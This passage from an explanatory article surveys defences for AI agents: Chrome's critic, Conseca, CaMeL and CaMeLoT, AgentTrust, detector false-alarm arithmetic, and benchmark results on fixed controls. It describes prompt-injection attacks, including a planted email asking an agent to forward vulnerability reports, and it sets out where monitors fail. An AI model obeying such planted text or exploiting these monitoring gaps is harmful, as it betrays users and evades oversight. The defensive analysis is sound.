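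5. If the critic rejects the action, the planning model has to propose another. After repeated failures, it can return control to the user.
6. At the checkout, the agent should pause so that the user can approve or complete the payment.

The browser can enforce the second step exactly. If a page tells the agent to copy something from the user's webmail, and the webmail isn't one of the task's sites, the agent can't read it, even if the critic would have allowed it. But a variant of the critic also judges whether new sites are relevant, and if it wrongly admits one, the browser will let the agent read that site.

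The limits don't prevent harm within an allowed site. The agent has to read and click on the shop's pages to do its job, so a hostile product review could persuade it to put the wrong item in the cart. Stopping this depends on the critic and the user. The critic has little information because, like auto mode's classifier, it doesn't receive the material the agent has read.

Some of Chrome's other checks don't involve a model. The browser keeps a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent opens one. When the model writes a web address itself, the browser allows only known public addresses, because an address can carry private data.

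Google's first version was simpler than this design because it kept only one list of sites, where the agent could both read and act. Parker gives no error rates for the critic or the gating function, so it isn't clear how much protection either adds.

### A policy written for each task

Conseca, the system by Tsai and Bagdasarian that generates a policy for each task, uses a language model to write rules and ordinary software to enforce them. In their example, Alice asks an agent to find her unread work emails and answer any that are urgent:

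1. A policy model receives Alice's request, the documentation for the agent's tools, and context that the developer trusts, such as names and email addresses. It doesn't receive the emails.
2. The model writes a policy and gives a reason for each rule. The agent may send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at work.com, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It may not delete anything.
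3. The developer can ask Alice to approve the policy before the agent starts.
4. The agent reads the emails and proposes a command.
5. Software compares the command with the policy. It runs the command if the policy allows it, and otherwise gives the agent the reason for the refusal.

An attacker can't use persuasive text to override a rule, because the final check involves no language model. To test this, Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email asking the agent to forward every message about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unprotected agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Their system, Conseca, blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to carry out any requests in her urgent emails.

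They also counted how many of 20 tasks the agent completed, averaged over five runs:

| Policy | Tasks completed (of 20) | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---:|---|
| No restrictions | 14.0 | No |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |
| No changes of any kind | 0 | Yes |

The agent completed about two fewer tasks in 20 with Conseca, while the strict fixed policy made it useless. This is encouraging but preliminary, because the researchers wrote the tasks themselves, used a model that is now old, and tried only one planted email. The test doesn't show how often the policy model writes a bad policy.

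Even the example policy has flaws. According to its stated reason, the recipient must be on the list of work contacts, but the rule accepts any address at work.com. The policy would also block a reply to an urgent email if the subject line didn't contain "urgent". The software would enforce both mistakes exactly as written. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the reasons match the rules, but experts can't review every task, and users who have to approve a policy each time may stop reading the policies.

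*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes Conseca as "deterministic enforcement of non-deterministic policies". It objects that the design assumes the policy model is safe, and that a hijacked agent could look for harmful actions the policy allows. Both objections are fair, but Conseca's policy model makes its judgment at a better point, before any untrusted text arrives, and produces rules that a person can read. Two runs of the same task may produce different policies, but the rules don't change during a run.

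The policy model doesn't have access to the emails, so if Alice says "carry out the tasks in my manager's email", it has to write a policy without information about which actions those tasks require. Conseca also checks each command separately, so it can't stop an agent from flooding someone's inbox with messages that are each permitted.

### Limits on where untrusted data can go

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text choose the agent's actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with an agent that looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting:

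1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program, which reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. This model never reads the channel.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the channel and returns an address.
3. The software running the program labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before the message goes out, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

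Text planted in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the plan already exists when the quarantined model reads the text. If the plan contains alternatives, the text may still affect which one the program follows.

Planted text can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. A policy could prevent this by refusing every address from an untrusted source, but it would also refuse Bob's real address, which comes from the same source. CaMeL guarantees which steps can happen, but software can't determine from a label whether an address is Bob's.

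The main drawback is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing what its tools return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent coordinates four specialists. Running CaMeL in every agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The engineers also had to document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the program must handle the output before any planner has seen it.

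CaMeL's guarantee doesn't carry over from one agent to a group. A coordinating agent may include untrusted text in a message to another agent, which then treats the whole message as its user's instructions. Multi-CaMeL addresses this by sending instructions and data separately, and its software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

In a separate test with 949 attacked tasks per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered the agents' success rate on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points.

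But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so for that model, CaMeL reduced useful work with no measurable benefit in the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might succeed. They also ran all their tests without the policies in CaMeL's fourth step. The results therefore don't cover attacks that only change a value, such as Bob's address, and adding policies could reduce useful work further.

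CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the plan before the agent does anything. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would notice a missing approval only when the agent reached that step, perhaps after hours of analysis. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every state the program could be in and every move between them. A program called a model checker then tests

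AG(isolated ⇒ approved)

where AG means "at every point on every possible path". If some path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and can repair the plan.

The same method can check that every open incident ticket eventually gets closed. Schneider's result rules this out for a monitor that sees only the run so far, but CaMeLoT can do it because it has the whole plan in advance. It can confirm only that the plan includes closing the ticket, not that the attempt will work. It may also reject some safe plans, because it simplifies loops by assuming they could continue or stop after any round.

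Copty and colleagues point out that guarantees like CaMeL's are relative to a specification, and ask where that specification comes from. CaMeLoT can use a language model to extract rules from the user's request. If the language model misreads the user's purpose, the model checker will correctly verify compliance with a mistaken rule.

### Context that interprets an alert

A detector can also begin with the action and consult context only if something looks suspicious. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes an open-source tool that checks each action before it runs:

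1. Software rewrites the proposed command in a plain form, so that unusual notation is less likely to hide what it does.
2. It compares the command with 170 rules and reaches one of four verdicts, which are allow, warn, review and block. An action with a warning still runs, while "review" sends the action to a person or a second policy.
3. A session tracker compares the latest actions with seven known harmful sequences, such as reading a secret and later sending data out. A match raises the risk level.
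4. If the verdict was "review", or "warn" without a match in the session tracker, a language model can judge the action in context. This step is optional.
5. The software keeps whichever verdict is more severe.

The model can stop an action that the rules would have let through with a warning. It can't clear a harmless action that the rules sent for review, and it never receives an action that the rules allowed without a warning. So it catches some extra harm but removes none of the rules' false alarms.

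In this arrangement, an attacker who deceives the model is no better off than against a system with only the rules, because the model can't make a verdict more lenient. If the model is unavailable, the action goes to review.

The rules reached the expected verdict in 95% of 300 scenarios that Yang assembled, and in 96.7% of another 630 after he patched the rules. The second figure doesn't measure performance on unseen cases, and neither figure measures how much the language model adds.

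Companies with too many alerts will want to use context to clear some of them. Copty and colleagues' results support this, since their monitor was better at ranking finished runs by how malicious they were when it had the agent's Intent Profile. But if context can cancel an alert, false but convincing context can also cancel one. A safer compromise is to use context to choose which alerts an analyst opens first, and to keep the rest on record.

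### When harm is rare

In the earlier example of 10,000 weekly actions, most alerts were false because so few actions were harmful. Stefan Axelsson made the same point about intrusion detection in 2000, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness. If a share π of actions is harmful, and a detector has a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of its alarms that are true is

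π(1 − *m*) / (π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*)

In a hypothetical case, a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. Detector A misses 17% of the harmful actions and flags 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it raises 83 true alarms and about 4,000 false ones. About 2% of its alarms are true, and catching every harmful action would raise that share only to 2.4%. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could flag no more than about one in 12,000 harmless actions.

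Now add detector B, which misses 10% and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Assume for the moment that its errors are independent of A's:

| When the company acts | True alarms (of 100) | False alarms (of 999,900) | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A flags the action | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| B flags the action | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both flag it | 75 | 40 | 65% |
| Either flags it | 98 | 14,000 | 0.7% |

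If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, A alone creates about 340 hours of work. Requiring both detectors to agree reduces that to less than 10 hours, but results in about eight more misses. Requiring agreement also saves computing time, because B only needs to examine the actions that A has flagged, as in auto mode's two stages.

Acting when either detector flags an action catches about 24 more harmful actions than requiring both, but raises roughly 590 extra false alarms for each additional one caught. This could be worthwhile for deleting a production database, but hardly for a $40 refund. The reviewer that Jing and colleagues added in AuthorizationPairs involved the same trade-off.

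The improvement from 2% to 65% depends heavily on the assumption that the detectors' errors are independent. A flags 4,000 harmless actions. If errors are independent, B also flags 1% of these, which leaves 40 false alarms when both must agree. If unusual but legitimate work tends to trigger both detectors, B might flag 20% of them, which would leave 800 false alarms and reduce the share of alarms that are true to about 9%. If B flagged every harmless action that A flagged, all 4,000 false alarms would remain.

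Misses can overlap in the same way. If B's 10 misses were all among A's 17, acting whenever either detector raises a flag would catch 90 harmful actions, as many as B catches alone. An attacker can make this worse by choosing only actions that both detectors miss.

Two language models that read the same false explanation are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A model that reads the conversation and a program that checks the destination address should share fewer mistakes, because they use different evidence. Both may still miss the same attack, for example if a thief has taken over an approved supplier's mailbox.

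Adding a fixed control reduces harm, but it also makes a larger share of the detector's alarms false. Suppose a sandbox prevents 90 of the 100 harmful actions and doesn't affect the harmless ones. Detector A catches about eight of the remaining 10, so roughly two harmful actions succeed instead of 17. But A still raises 4,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 480 is now true, and analysts may start to ignore them. The company might do better to make the detector less sensitive, since there is less harm left to justify so many interruptions.

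### What official guidance recommends

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more emphasis on fixed controls than on detection. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes language models as "inherently confusable" and recommends focusing more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. It warns that an attacker who can manipulate a model that calls tools could do as much damage as someone with direct access to those tools.

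In SQL injection, an older attack than prompt injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can largely prevent this by keeping commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as text. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the NCSC published its advice on 8 December 2025 and thinks prompt injection may be harder to counteract than SQL injection.

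The NCSC also cites the 2025 paper on CaMeL as one of the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through a system's design. The NCSC objects to relying only on keeping malicious content away from the model, but it doesn't rule out classifiers.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to secure AI agents. Respondents included the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks. According to a summary of the replies by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, the most common requests included a deterministic layer to enforce policy, credentials limited to what each agent needs, and monitoring that allows people to undo an agent's actions. Respondents also wanted more human oversight where the risks are higher.

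These are requests to NIST, not NIST's recommendations, but they show considerable support for using fixed controls and monitoring together. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm. Such an agent may not have broken any access rule, so a company that checks only permissions might not record an incident.

### Are fixed controls enough on their own?

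Fixed controls are fast and predictable, and an attacker's persuasive wording doesn't affect them. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) argues for a mandatory check of this kind between every agent and its tools. The system converts each proposed action to a standard form and compares it with a policy and the current state of the environment. The same action, policy and state always produce the same verdict. If the check itself fails, the system denies or defers the action.

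Faramesh took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to make a decision in Fatmi's test, whereas Conseca can take seconds to write a policy for a task. Faramesh also records what each decision was based on, so an investigator can repeat the decision later, which is much harder with a language model.

Fatmi leaves out the question of whether an action's purpose is right because he thinks answering it would undermine these guarantees. He built the system himself and tested it on a single workstation, so the speed may not carry over to a large company. The more important limitation is that a policy can enforce only distinctions that someone has written down and the software can check.

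One objection is that fixed controls can't separate permitted and forbidden uses of the same tool. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for six coding agents, all running on the GLM-5.2 model. They gave the agents legitimate coding tasks in environments that also contained attacks, and ran each task with a security control on and off. Automatic checks counted how much of the legitimate work the agents completed and how many of the attackers' aims they carried out.

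In the first row of the table below, a second language model reviewed the agents' requests for permission. With the reviewer off, the agents skipped these requests. All changes are in percentage points:

| Control | Change in attack success | Change in legitimate work completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Review by a second model | −66.4 | −18.3 |
| No unapproved network access | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |
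| Only listed commands allowed | −48.1 | −1.5 |
| Listed commands forbidden | −40.4 | +5.2 |
| Limits on which files agents can use | −48.1 | +0.3 |
| Limits on external tools | −28.1 | +0.5 |

The rows show that fixed controls vary greatly in how much legitimate work they prevent. They don't show which control is best, because each row used different tasks, usually only two to four. Cutting off the network reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the agents no longer passed 162 checks on legitimate work, 161 of which required a network connection. Similarly, most of the work that read-only mode prevented involved saving changes.

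Narrower controls did far better. Forbidding particular commands even increased the amount of legitimate work completed, partly because it stopped some attacks that had spoiled the agents' output by copying secret keys into their reports. Fixed controls sacrifice much useful work when honest and harmful actions need the same capability, but little when a rule can separate them.

Engineers can sometimes create that separation by splitting a broad tool into narrower ones. An agent that downloads software packages from one server doesn't need access to the whole internet, and one that issues refunds may need to send money only to the customer's original card. Each split reduces what a classifier has to judge. But somebody has to maintain the extra rules, and Zhu and colleagues found that agents could sometimes reach a forbidden operation through a different tool or command that the rules allowed.

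Many products leave this work to the customer. In a survey of 40 coding agents, the same researchers confirmed 205 cases where a product offered one of ten security-related settings. In 109 of those cases, the user had to switch the setting on. Of these 109 settings, 26 were automatic approval, which makes an agent less safe, but another 30 were read-only modes.

Having a model review requests reduced attack success from 95.6% to 29.2%, but it also reduced the legitimate work completed from 95.4% to 77.1%. A company that replaced all its fixed controls with a classifier would still lose some useful work, and it would no longer have a firm limit on the damage from a mistake.

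For refunds, that limit is easy to set. A company could have its software pay only to the original card, cap total refunds at $5,000 a month, and use a classifier to judge each claim until the cap is reached. Even if the classifier approved every false claim, the month's loss couldn't exceed $5,000, as long as the software has no bugs and the agent has no other way to pay. A better classifier would reduce the loss further. In a busy month, though, the cap would also block refunds that customers were owed, and somebody would have to decide whether to raise it.
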